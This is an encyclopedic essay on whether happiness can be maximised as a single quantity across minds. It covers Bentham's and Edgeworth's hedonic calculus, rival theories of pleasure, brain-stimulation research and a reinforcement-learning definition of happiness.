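# Can happiness be maximised as a quantity across all kinds of minds? The "fairy dust" objection to hedonic utility

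## What it means to maximise happiness, and what the objection says

Total hedonistic utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure, minus displeasure, over all minds. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure makes a life go better and only displeasure makes it go worse. The utilitarian part adds that pleasure matters equally whoever feels it, and that people ought to bring about as much of it as they can. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether artificial systems can fare well or badly, compares hedonism with two other main theories, one on which a life goes well when people get what they want and one on which it goes well when it contains certain good things, such as knowledge or friendship. Hedonists can value friendship too, but only for the pleasure it brings.

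On this theory, happiness is a quantity. A mind's hedonic utility is the number that measures its balance of pleasure over displeasure. The "fairy dust" objection is that anyone who tries to maximise this number is treating happiness as a uniform substance that someone could easily make and add to any mind.

### Bentham's calculus

The theory descends from Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, who explained how to add up pleasures and pains in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Later writers named his method the felicific calculus. He intended it for lawmakers, reasoning that they use pleasures and pains as tools and so should know how much force each one has.

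Bentham wrote that the value of a pleasure to one person, considered by itself, depends on four circumstances: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, and how soon it will come, which he called propinquity. He added two more for judging the act that produces the pleasure. Fecundity is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. Heavy drinking, for example, gives intense pleasure but has low purity because pain is likely to follow. Bentham noted that fecundity and purity are, strictly speaking, properties of the act and not of the pleasure. The last circumstance is extent, the number of people the act affects.

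The calculation starts with the person the act affects most directly. We add up the immediate and later pleasures it gives that person, then subtract the immediate and later pains. We do the same for everyone else and add the balances together. If there is more pleasure than pain overall, the act has a good tendency for the community as a whole.

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this before every moral judgement or every law. He wanted it "always kept in view", so that ordinary reasoning could come as near to it as circumstances allow. He also denied that it was new. The value of an estate in land, he pointed out, already rises and falls with how long the owner will have it, how surely and how soon. But he conceded that nobody considers the intensity of the pleasures the land will give, since that depends on what each owner does with it. His example therefore shows people reckoning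 with duration, certainty and nearness, which can already be measured in units of time and probability, but not with intensity, which any total of pleasure must include.

### The formula for total happiness

In modern notation the sum takes one line:

W = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

W is the total happiness in an outcome. The subscript i identifies a mind, and Σᵢ means "add over all minds". The term hᵢ(t) is the valence of that mind's experience at time t, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Valence is positive when the experience is pleasant, negative when it is unpleasant, and zero when it is neither. The integral, ∫ … dt, adds up these values over the whole time the mind exists.

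Suppose Ann spends three hours at a level of +2 and then four hours with a toothache at −1. She contributes 6 − 4 = 2 to W. Ben spends five hours at +1 and contributes 5, so W is 7. A single mind at +7 for one hour would give the same W, so on this theory the two outcomes are equally good. Who feels the pleasure, when they feel it, and what it is about matter only through their effect on h.

This line includes most of Bentham's list. Intensity is the height of h, duration is the stretch of time, and extent is the sum over minds. Fecundity and purity need no separate terms, because the area under the curve already includes later pleasures and pains. Certainty doesn't make a pleasure better once it arrives, but it matters when someone has to choose before knowing the outcome, and they then weight each possible W by its probability. Nearness in time matters only if it affects certainty.

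In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of the integral ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where dn stands for a sentient individual, dt for an instant of time and dp for a just perceivable increment of pleasure. That increment, the smallest step up in pleasure that a person can notice, is a proposal for the missing unit. Two years later, in *Mathematical Psychics*, he imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that records the height of someone's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two times, Edgeworth wrote, is the area between that curve and the zero line. No such instrument existed, and he did not claim that one did.

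### Hedonic utility and decision utility

Economists and decision theorists also talk about maximising utility, but they usually don't mean happiness. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two senses of the word. "Experienced utility" is hedonic quality, which is what Bentham meant. "Decision utility" is the weight of an outcome in a decision. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected number. Those numbers are the agent's decision utility. An agent doesn't need to feel anything to have a decision utility, so even a chess program can have one.

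People's decision utility and hedonic utility often rank options differently. Suppose a man spends every evening in hospital with a dying brother who no longer recognises him. He knows that he would enjoy the cinema more and would forget his guilt by the end of the opening credits, but he visits his brother anyway. The visit has higher decision utility for him even though the film has higher hedonic utility, and he has made no mistake in his reasoning.

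Mistakes do create the same gap between choice and pleasure, though. Kahneman and colleagues cite psychological research in which people systematically misjudge past experiences and can come to prefer the less pleasant option. Choice is therefore a poor measure of pleasure, even for someone who seeks only pleasure.

The distinction between decision utility and hedonic utility matters because decision theory can seem to support hedonism when it does not. A proof that consistent agents behave as if they were maximising some utility function is not evidence that they maximise happiness, or that they should. The fairy dust objection is aimed at hedonic utility. An agent whose decision utility ranks hospital visits above films is not thereby treating happiness as a quantity to be maximised.

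### Five assumptions

Anyone who wants to use W as a goal, and to pursue it by whatever means work best, relies on five assumptions.

1. *Pleasure is one property.* The formula has a single variable h, so a hot bath, a good joke and a finished proof must all be pleasant in the same sense, and differ in how much. Nelson (2020) defends a hedonism of this kind, on which all pleasures feel fundamentally alike. Fred Feldman, himself a philosopher of hedonism, flatly denies it in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* (1997): of the supposed uniform sensation of pleasure he writes that "there simply is no such feeling". It is not even agreed what sort of thing a pleasure is. When someone enjoys a view over a city, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks in its entry on hedonism, is the pleasure the view, the enjoyment of it, or the pleasurableness of the enjoyment?

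2. *Pleasure has a cardinal scale*, on which the sizes of differences have meaning as well as the order. Order alone will not do. If a bath is better than a joke and a joke is better than a slice of toast, it is still open whether a bath and a slice of toast beat two jokes. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw how much hangs on this. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, called it the most fundamental assumption in the very idea of greatest happiness, because pleasures without determinate quantitative relations cannot be parts of a total. A chapter later Sidgwick admitted that no observation can confirm it. A pleasure exists only while someone feels it, and the comparison with other pleasures mostly takes place in imagination. He did allow that some pleasures might outweigh any amount of others, in which case the calculator could simply ignore the lesser ones. But ordinary prudence, Sidgwick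 thought, takes for granted that all human pleasures and pains stand in finite ratios to each other.

3. *The scale is common to all minds.* Ann's +2 must be twice Ben's +1 in fact, and not merely on paper. Edgeworth wrote this down as an axiom, covering every sort of pleasure in every sentient being. He did not think that all beings enjoy things equally. He held that capacity for pleasure generally rises with evolution, and he concluded that those with more of it should receive more of the means to pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces where this led: a ranking that took in a famous gorilla called Pongo and then human races, sexes and classes, and that gave existing hierarchies the look of science. The axiom licenses comparisons. It does not supply the figures, and Edgeworth appears to have filled them in from the prejudices of his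 day.

4. *The amounts add.* The value of an outcome is the sum of the values in the separate minds, with nothing extra for fairness and nothing off for a bad distribution. Edgeworth's version was that if one pleasure stands n just perceivable steps above zero and another stands one step above it, the first is worth as much as the second enjoyed by n times as many people, or for n times as long. He put this forward as a practical principle and said openly that it was not proof against "metaphysical subtleties".

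5. *Pleasure can be produced apart from its usual causes*, which in people include food, company, rest and success. The formula itself does not require this. It is a claim about how minds work, and it determines what a maximiser would actually do. A forum post, *My main problem with utilitarianism*, starts from the claim that modern economies supply vastly more of what people want than their ancestors had, without making them much happier, and infers that the only realistic way to raise happiness significantly is to alter the brain's happiness function directly. The essay *Hedonic Utilitarianism* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view: pleasure and pain balance out over a life, much as a car's accelerator pedal goes down and comes back up. If that were true, W would stay close to zero whatever anybody did. Neither piece offers much beyond the suggestion.

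### The dilemma

The label "fairy dust" has no settled author. The image is of pleasure as a powder that is the same wherever it lands and can be measured out, so two pinches are twice as much as one. The powder works on whatever it touches, regardless of what the recipient is or has done. Edgeworth's essay quotes a loosely related phrase from a contemporary, Barratt, who doubted that the pleasures of affection and virtue "come from pleasure-stuff at all". By "stuff" Barratt meant the material from which pleasure comes, such as wealth, whereas in the fairy dust image the stuff is pleasure itself.

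One might object to a plan to cover the world in fairy dust because fairy dust does not exist, or because a world covered in it would not be worth having even if it did. The objection combines these two complaints into a dilemma.

If pleasure is not one property, or has no cardinal scale, or has no scale common to all minds, or cannot be added up, then "maximise happiness" is not a definite goal. Suppose one policy gives Ann 3 units of pleasure and Ben 1, while another gives Ann 1 and Ben 2. The first wins by 4 to 3. But if each of Ben's units counts for three, the second wins by 7 (1 + 6) to 6 (3 + 3). If some fact fixes the exchange rate between Ann's pleasure and Ben's, at most one of these calculations is right. Otherwise, two people could both follow the instruction correctly and choose different policies. Some choices may still have a definite answer, because a policy that is better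 for both Ann and Ben wins at any exchange rate, but few real choices are like that.

If instead all five assumptions hold, the best outcome is the one that gets the most pleasure out of the available resources, and it may contain nothing but easily produced pleasure. In an example from *Hedonic Utilitarianism*, engineers grow mouse brains in jars and keep each one in bliss for about ten years. If this is the most energy-efficient way to make pleasure, the theory implies that we should turn the Earth into a mouse-brain factory, clearing away all other life except a few humans to run it. The same reasoning could instead favour hedonium, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), following Nick Bostrom, defines as matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per kilogram and second. It could also favour a single insatiable enjoyer,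 the "utility monster" that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* borrows from Robert Nozick. A convinced hedonist can reply that the best outcome is simply this strange. So this half of the dilemma shows what the theory implies, but it refutes the theory only for people who find those implications unacceptable.

The first half of the objection requires at least one of the assumptions about measurement to be false, while the second requires all of them to be true. A critic can say that the maximiser has a problem either way, but cannot claim that both problems are real at once, so each half needs its own support. Evidence for one half will tend to weaken the other. If neuroscientists found a sound measure of pleasure that worked alike in mice and people, the charge of indefiniteness would weaken and the mouse-brain factory would become a more serious worry.

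*Hedonic Utilitarianism* maintains that there is no way to compare feelings between different subjects, but then asks readers to suppose that mouse brains are the most efficient source of pleasure on Earth, which compares mice with all other subjects. The two claims are consistent because the first is only about knowledge. The essay allows that total happiness exists in theory, though nobody can observe it. But this also makes the objection weaker, because the goal remains fully definite even if nobody could tell how close they had come to it.

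Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguishes two questions in his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The first is whether all kinds of happiness fit on one scale, and the second is whether people should care about the things that make them happy, apart from the happiness itself. He rejects the idea that only happiness counts, and would still reject it if a hedonimeter could measure happiness perfectly. He does not want to become a pleasure centre in a vat, because he values a life with actual complications and not just the feeling of one.

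## What pleasure is, and whether it can be raised apart from its causes

Anyone trying to produce pleasure without its usual causes has to know what pleasure is. Philosophers have two main answers. On the felt-quality theory, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. On the attitudinal theory, it is pleasant because of the person's attitude to it, such as enjoying it or wanting it to continue. Suppose Ann and Ben drink the same wine and it tastes the same to both, but Ann enjoys it and Ben is indifferent. On the attitudinal theory, only Ann has a pleasure. A felt-quality theorist has to reply either that both have one or that the wine feels different to Ben.

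The early utilitarians mostly thought of pleasure as a feeling. Millgram (2009), in *What's the Use of Utility?*, traces this view to their belief that things matter because we have a stake in them, and not the other way round. They thought having a stake in something was a state of mind, and people in nineteenth-century Britain usually modelled states of mind on sensations.

### Ingredient, tone or attitude

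In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Daniel Pallies defines the felt-quality theory as the claim that an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of a certain set of felt qualities. In the simplest version, the set has one member, so all pleasures feel exactly alike. Pallies thinks G. E. Moore may have believed this, but that no contemporary philosopher does.

Two less extreme versions have more support. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, argues that every pleasant experience contains a distinctive feeling among its other parts. Others, including Shelly Kagan and Roger Crisp, compare pleasantness to vividness, which a red and a green can share even though they are different colours. Philosophers call this the hedonic tone theory.

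Of the two versions, Bramble's is closer to fairy dust. If pleasantness is an ingredient, then in principle someone could separate it from the bath or the joke and produce it on its own. Bramble thinks some experiences are already like this, and gives euphoria and orgasm as examples of what seems to be pure pleasurableness. If pleasantness is more like vividness, nobody can have it on its own, just as nobody can see vividness without a colour. It could still vary along a single scale, which is all the formula for total happiness requires, but a maximiser could produce it only as a feature of some other experience.

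Attitudinal theorists disagree about which attitude counts. Fred Feldman thinks it is an attitude of its own kind, while Chris Heathwood thinks it is a desire. On Heathwood's view, a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants that very sensation, as it occurs, for its own sake. Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, prefers enjoyment because it requires the fewest assumptions. You can enjoy a melody without judging it to be desirable or wanting it to go on.

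On Heathwood's theory, hedonic utility is still different from decision utility. The man who visits his dying brother instead of going to the cinema wants to make the visit, but he doesn't want the sensations he has during it for their own sake, so the visit is not a pleasure for him on this theory either.

### What a hot bath and a finished proof have in common

The best-known objection to the felt-quality theory, called the heterogeneity problem, is that pleasant experiences don't seem to have any feeling in common. Skidelsky asks what could unite eating pickled walnuts, listening to Peking opera and reading economic statistics, except that some people take pleasure in them. Sidgwick had looked for a common quality a century earlier and found only that the feelings were all in some sense "desirable". The attitudinal theory avoids the problem because people can take the same attitude to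 very different things.

Felt-quality theorists have several replies. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, denies that there is a real problem and argues that explaining pleasure by desire gets the explanation backwards. We want a massage because it is pleasant. If it were pleasant only because we wanted it, we could not give its pleasantness as our reason for wanting it. Eden Lin has developed a different reply, though he doesn't endorse the theory it belongs to. He accepts that eating salty peanuts feels nothing like sunbathing, but suggests that each experience is only part of a pleasure, and that the complete pleasures do feel alike. Pallies answers that he knows what it is like to eat peanuts and to sunbathe, that both are pleasant, and that they seem to have no feeling in common.

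A third reply is that people are bad at inspecting their own pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cites research suggesting that demanding tasks reduce activity in brain systems that may represent how we feel. Trying hard to examine a pleasure might therefore make it harder to detect, so Sidgwick, who looked for a common feeling and found none, could have missed it. This weakens his objection, but it weakens the case for a common feeling just as much, because the main evidence for one is also introspection.

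Heathwood raises another difficulty for the arithmetic of total happiness. The formula subtracts displeasure from pleasure, so the two have to be opposites, but feelings don't generally have opposites. Middle C on a piano feels different from F sharp on a banjo, but it isn't the opposite. Attitudinal theorists can easily explain how pleasure and displeasure are opposites, because wanting something to be so is the opposite of wanting it not to be so. Felt-quality theorists need a further explanation, and some have developed accounts on which the two are clear opposites, so the objection isn't decisive.

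The attitudinal theory also has problems. Smuts describes watching a devastating episode of the television drama *Scenes from a Marriage*. He wanted the experience while he was having it, but he didn't find it at all pleasant. Bramble argues that at any moment we are getting hundreds of faint pleasures from colours, shapes and symmetries, and that it is fanciful to think we have a separate attitude to each one. Some feelings also seem pleasant or unpleasant whatever our attitude to them. Even Heathwood admits that it can seem incredible that stepping barefoot on a tack hurts only because of our attitude to the feeling.

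Pallies tries to combine the two theories. In one version of his proposal, an experience is pleasant for someone if it feels a certain way and the person is robustly disposed, on noticing such an experience, to want experiences that feel that way for their own sake. This allows for Bramble's unnoticed pleasures, because a person can have a disposition that isn't triggered. It also doesn't require all pleasures to feel alike. But on this view a maximiser can't create pleasure just by producing a certain feeling, because the feeling is pleasant only in a mind with the right disposition.

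### What this means for other minds

According to the felt-quality theory, whether a fish or a machine has pleasure depends on what it feels, and its behaviour can only be indirect evidence. If pleasantness is an ingredient, anyone who reproduced it in a new kind of brain would produce pleasure there, whatever the rest of the brain was like. But the theory also allows for a creature that has the feeling and doesn't care about it at all. Heathwood and David Sobel find it hard to believe that such a creature is any better off. Their opponents reply that it would still have a reason to seek the feeling.

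On the attitudinal theory, what is pleasant for one mind need not be pleasant for another. A being that wanted the sensation of a burn for its own sake would find burns pleasant. A maximiser could therefore increase pleasure by changing what people want while leaving their sensations as they are. The forum post *My main problem with utilitarianism* similarly proposes making people happy with what they already have. Heathwood's version still requires a sensation to want, so a language model that pursued goals without feeling anything would have no pleasure.

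Accounts of pleasure as an attitude differ on how sophisticated the attitude must be. Bennett Helm holds that pleasures and pains are evaluations that make sense only within a larger pattern of concerns, such as a concern for the safety of one's body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a kitten with a bruised leg would then need a concern for its bodily integrity before it could hurt. It adds that, on Helm's view, it is hard to see why a dying patient would need morphine if he no longer cared about keeping his body intact and wanted only a quick death. Enjoyment in Skidelsky's sense requires a much less sophisticated attitude, and he sees no difficulty in ascribing attitudes to babies and dogs. We can find out whether a dog is happy about going for a walk in particular by varying the walk and watching what happens.

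David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, believes that one axis of pleasure and pain runs through all human experience. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts, he points out that nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic. He explains masochism by saying that pain in certain rituals releases the body's own opioids, and that a drug blocking the opioids would take away the fun. If he is right, masochists share the axis with everyone else and differ only in what moves them along it. This supports the idea that creatures with similar chemistry have the axis in common, but it doesn't show that an artificial mind would have it too. Pearce himself can't say how a mind with a second, unfamiliar axis of value would choose between the two.

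### Wanting and liking

The most direct way to raise pleasure apart from its causes would be to stimulate the brain. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put a fine wire into a rat's brain and let the rat press a lever to send a current through it. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay in favour of engineering happiness, reports that each pulse in such experiments was tiny and lasted less than a second, so the rat had to press again to get another. At the most rewarding sites, rats pressed up to 10,000 times an hour. They would carry on for a day and a night without rest, and cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Stimulating most of the brain had no such effect, and at some sites the rats worked to avoid the current.

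The essay concludes that stimulating the pleasure centres never becomes boring, but the experiments show only that the rats kept pressing. To infer pleasure from this, we would have to assume that animals work hardest for what feels best. Yet a person can scratch an itch or refresh a web page hundreds of times without enjoying it more than the first time, or at all.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge tested this assumption by looking for a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on effort. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward pathways, stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge also found that electrical stimulation could make rats eat greedily without increasing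 their signs of liking the food. He concluded that "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of getting it, depend on partly separate brain systems. These experiments show that the famous lever-pressing is poor evidence of pleasure. Direct intervention may still be able to raise pleasure, since opioid drugs injected into certain small brain areas did increase the signs of liking. But even lip-licking is an outward reaction, and someone who doubts that rats have conscious feelings could accept all the results.

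Human patients can also describe what stimulation feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave several patients buttons that stimulated their own brains. One man said that stimulation at one site felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached it, even though he pressed the button frantically. The button he pressed most gave him the frustrating sense of being about to remember something, which he didn't describe as pleasant. Heath's patients were very few and seriously ill, so their experiences may not be typical. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, only depressed or deeply unhappy people self-stimulate compulsively.

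The same essay contrasts two drugs. Rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin keep taking it but still eat and sleep. With unlimited cocaine, they do almost nothing else and die within a month. Heroin acts on opioid receptors and cocaine keeps dopamine active for longer, so this fits the idea that wanting, more than pleasure, drives compulsion. But the comparison isn't clean, because opioids also increase dopamine release. A maximiser who measured pleasure by the effort animals make to get a drug would choose cocaine, and might end up maximising craving instead.

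### Happiness as a measure of how things are going

The psychologist Falk Lieder thinks real liking would be the wrong thing to maximise even if engineers could produce it as easily as lever-pressing. In *Against maximizing happiness* he compares feelings to school grades. It usually feels good to reach a personal goal and bad to fail, so our feelings give us a rough measure of how well we are doing. He applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A school that aims only at high grades can teach to the test or mark more generously, and then the grades no longer reflect what its pupils have learned. Lieder compares using drugs to produce euphoria in a miserable life to fighting global warming by tinkering with thermometers, because the feeling no longer reflects how well the person is doing.

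The comparison with a thermometer works well if happiness is treated as evidence. If I feel that my life is going well only because someone has stimulated my brain, my feeling is no evidence about my life. But a hedonist values pleasure because it matters to the person who feels it, not as evidence, and no reading matters to a thermometer in that way. Lieder's argument needs the further premise that what really matters is achieving our goals, which hedonists deny.

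We can test the premise by separating pleasure from what usually comes with it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, uses this method to tell what is good in itself from what is good only because of something else. If someone wins the lottery and immediately loses it all in a bad investment, winning seems to have done them no good, so it was never good in itself. Pearce's example of neuropathic pain gives a very different result. Such pain can be agonising without carrying any information, like a thermometer stuck at its highest reading. A doctor who relieves it has only "tinkered with the thermometer", yet has obviously helped the patient. This is a strong reason to think that pain matters apart from what it signals. The case for pleasure is less clear, because many people who would readily remove meaningless pain would not want a life of meaningless pleasure. Robert Nozick raised this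 issue with his imaginary experience machine.

"Happiness" can also mean being happy about something, which is harder to produce on its own than pleasure. Skidelsky points out that you can take pleasure in a glass of Château Lafite without knowing what it is, or while thinking it a terrible waste of money. But to be happy about something, you have to believe that it is the case and that it is in some way good. A mother can be happy about her daughter's recovery only if she believes that her daughter has recovered. If the daughter were still ill, an engineer would have to give the mother a false belief to make her happy about the recovery, but could give her pleasure without deceiving her.

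Economists have also treated part of happiness as a signal. Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, propose that how happy someone feels is the sum of elation and baseline mood. Elation depends on recent news about how well the person's life will go by their own preferences. Baseline mood lasts longer, and Kimball and Willis compare it to health or entertainment. People value it, but they often knowingly give some of it up for other goals. Their argument for elation is that a permanent improvement in someone's circumstances should make that person permanently better off, but reported happiness tends to drift back towards where it was.

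### A formula for happiness

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn the idea of happiness as news into an equation. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called a reward. It tries to get as much reward as possible over time, and it counts later rewards for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. It also keeps an estimate, V̂, of the total discounted reward still to come. Daswani and Leike define its happiness at step t as:

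happiness = rₜ + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here rₜ is the reward, h is the agent's history before the step, and h′ is its history afterwards, including the latest action, observation and reward. The agent is happy when the number is positive, because things turned out better than it expected. Computer scientists already called this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates.

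Happiness in this sense has two parts. The first is how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected, which Daswani and Leike call the payout. The second is the change in how much reward the agent expects later, which they call good news. In their example, Mary is flying on a budget airline when a flight attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts drinking it, she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

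Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The total discounted reward to come is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent has learned this, its happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If the reward then doubles to 2 while the agent still expects 10, its happiness rises to 2 + 9 − 10 = 1. As the agent learns, its estimate rises towards the new correct value of 20. When the estimate reaches 15, its happiness is 2 + 13.5 − 15 = 0.5, and at 20 it is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0. The agent now gets twice as much reward but is no happier than at the start. If the reward then drops back to 1, its happiness falls to −1, although the same reward used to leave it at 0.

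Daswani and Leike prove a general version of this. An agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does and however good or bad the environment is. It can still have good and bad luck, but these cancel out on average.

This would make happiness a very odd thing to maximise. Suppose the agent's estimate has to rise from 10 to 20. If the agent raises it after each step by a tenth of its happiness, it gets 100 units of happiness in total. If it raises the estimate by half its happiness instead, it gets only 20. The slower learner gets five times as much happiness from the same improvement. An agent that never learns does better still. If its rewards are always at least 1 and its estimate stays at 5, its happiness is at least 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 at every step. Daswani and Leike note that an agent with such a fixed, pessimistic estimate wouldn't take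 any sensible actions.

A hedonist could reasonably say that this isn't what they want to maximise. An agent that has learned to expect constant torture has a happiness of zero on this definition, and nobody would call that a neutral life. Daswani and Leike can answer that reward corresponds to pleasure in their framework, and that happiness is something else. A hedonist should then add up rewards, but Daswani and Leike themselves raise a problem with this. If we add 100 to every reward the agent ever gets, the total goes up enormously, yet the best actions stay the same and the agent faces essentially the same task. Making pleasure would be as easy as changing a constant in a program. This is close to fairy dust, and it is hard to believe that it would do the agent any good.

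The definition also does not cover whether the agent feels anything, a question Daswani and Leike deliberately set aside. It does not provide a common unit either. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, the agent's happiness is also ten times larger once it has adjusted, although its task is the same. Daswani and Leike accept that the size of the number therefore cannot be used to compare two agents, and that only its sign is informative.

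### Testing the formula on people

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data that Robb Rutledge and colleagues had collected with a smartphone game. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, the game asked how happy they were at that moment. Daswani and Leike excluded players whose later ratings never changed, which left 17,658.

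Daswani and Leike's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness people reported, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rutledge's own model reached 0.60, and a model that simply equated happiness with accumulated reward reached 0.59. Their result is still somewhat creditable, because Rutledge's model used three weights fitted to human data, whereas they had settled on their definition beforehand. It also rose to 0.60 when they allowed for people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy gains. But they rightly call the comparison inconclusive. Players could expect to win close to nothing on average, so almost any reward was also a surprise, and the effects of reward and surprise could hardly be separated. An experiment that separated them would need to give people large rewards that they fully expected.

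Ordinary life provides something closer to that experiment. Psychologists have followed people through lottery wins, accidents, marriage, divorce and paralysis, and in most cases their happiness returned to roughly its earlier level. This is called hedonic adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. Daswani and Leike explain it as people learning to predict their new rewards correctly. But chronic pain and mental illness seem to keep making people unhappy long after they stop being news. Some people are also consistently more cheerful than others, and Daswani and Leike admit that their definition doesn't explain why. Kimball and Willis can account for this with baseline mood, but that means at least one part of happiness isn't a response to news.

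### Raising the whole scale

The hedonist's reply starts from those differences between people. If some people are naturally more cheerful than others, the level to which happiness returns depends partly on biology, and biology can change. *Wirehead Hedonism* explains the treadmill by natural selection. Contented animals were less likely to notice danger or look for something better, so evolution favoured brains that soon bring happiness back down. This explains why adaptation exists, but gives no reason to think it is inevitable. The essay predicts that genetic engineering will be able to raise the set-point, the level around which a person's mood varies, far above anything we know today.

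Pearce wants to shift the whole range of feeling upwards, which also answers the thermometer comparison. If every feeling rose by the same amount, a burn would still feel worse than a warm bath, and the difference would still prompt people to take their hand off the stove. The worst moments would just be less pleasant than the best ones. Lieder's objection applies much better to a button that produces the same bliss whatever happens, because it would remove these differences and the information they carry.

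Pearce's proposal looks a lot like adding 100 to all of an agent's rewards, which raises their level but leaves every comparison between them the same. On Daswani and Leike's definition, this would have no lasting effect on happiness. Pearce therefore has to hold that creatures like us feel the level itself, and that there is a real zero point between pleasant and unpleasant experience. Depression gives some support for his view, since it doesn't seem to be just a series of disappointments, and effective treatment appears to raise a person's mood as a whole.

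It is much less certain that anyone could raise the level as far as Pearce hopes. Differences between cheerful and gloomy people show that the set-point varies within the human range, but not that it could rise far above that range. *Wirehead Hedonism* also argues that drugs acting on dopamine make animals more curious and motivated, so happier people needn't become passive. But if dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking, this is evidence about motivation, not bliss. Pearce himself says the change would have to be safe, intelligent and conservative, and calls this "a big 'if'".

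## Putting numbers on the happiness of one person

Pearce's plan to shift every feeling upwards and the formula for total happiness both assume that feelings come in amounts that can be above or below zero. Whether this is true even within one person depends on what kind of scale valence has.

### Order, intervals and a true zero

An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. We know that the runner who came second in a race beat the runner who came third, but we can't work out from their positions by how much. We could replace 1, 2 and 3 with any other rising numbers and lose no information. An interval scale also gives the sizes of differences. In Celsius, 30° is as far above 20° as 20° is above 10°, but 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because 0° is set at the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can say that one plank is twice as long as another. Interval and ratio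 scales are both cardinal.

To add up a person's happiness over time, we need more than a ranking of her hours from worst to best. Suppose Ann can spend an hour at a wonderful concert and an hour in dull traffic, or two pleasant hours at home. If we give dull, pleasant and wonderful hours the values 1, 2 and 4, the concert and traffic total 5 and the hours at home total 4. If we give them 1, 3 and 4, the concert and traffic still total 5, but the hours at home total 6. Both sets of values match Ann's ranking of the hours.

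An interval scale would settle this, because the two evenings are equally long. When the lengths differ, we also need a true zero. A life of 60 years at level 3 totals 180, while one of 80 years at level 2 totals 160. If we move the zero down so that every level rises by 2, the totals become 300 and 320, and the longer life now has the higher total. The usual survey scale from 0 to 10 has no true zero, because its 0 stands for the worst answer and not for a neutral feeling. If we added up these answers unadjusted, almost any extra day of life would increase the total, however miserable it was.

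### Edgeworth's smallest steps

Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. If Ann's bath is twelve such steps above neutral and a joke is four, the bath is three times as pleasant as the joke only if all the steps are the same size. Steps that are each barely noticeable may still differ in size. When Ann is tired, she might notice only eight steps between neutral and the same bath. This could be because she enjoys it less or because she is worse at telling pleasures apart.

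Research on other sensations gives a further reason for doubt. For many stimuli, the smallest change people can notice is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus. If we measure sensation by counting these noticeable steps, each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount. But Kahneman and colleagues point out that when people rate the strength of a sensation directly, their ratings often follow a power function, so each doubling multiplies the rating by the same factor. For three stimuli, each double the last, counting steps might give 10, 20 and 30, while direct ratings might give 10, 15 and 22.5. The two methods put the stimuli in the same order but give different intervals between them, so Edgeworth would need a reason to prefer counting steps.

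### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues start from what they call instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a moment. People can report it as it happens, for example by moving a knob or by answering whenever a beeper sounds. The reports form a curve over time, and total utility is meant to be the area under it, as with Edgeworth's imaginary hedonimeter. Kahneman and colleagues add an account of when the area is the right thing to measure. It has three main conditions:

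1. Adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its total utility.
2. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that, given a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

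∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the reported instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals 0 for a neutral moment. Apart from the zero, the reports need only be ordinal, since v turns them into a ratio scale.

The extra information comes from trade-offs with time. If two minutes at one level of pain are as bad as one minute at a higher level, v must make the higher level twice as bad. So the theorem requires someone to judge how much time at one level makes up for time at another, not just to rank moments, and the total is only as reliable as those judgements. If raising two experiences by the same amount for the same time also never changes their ranking, we can drop v and add up the reports directly.

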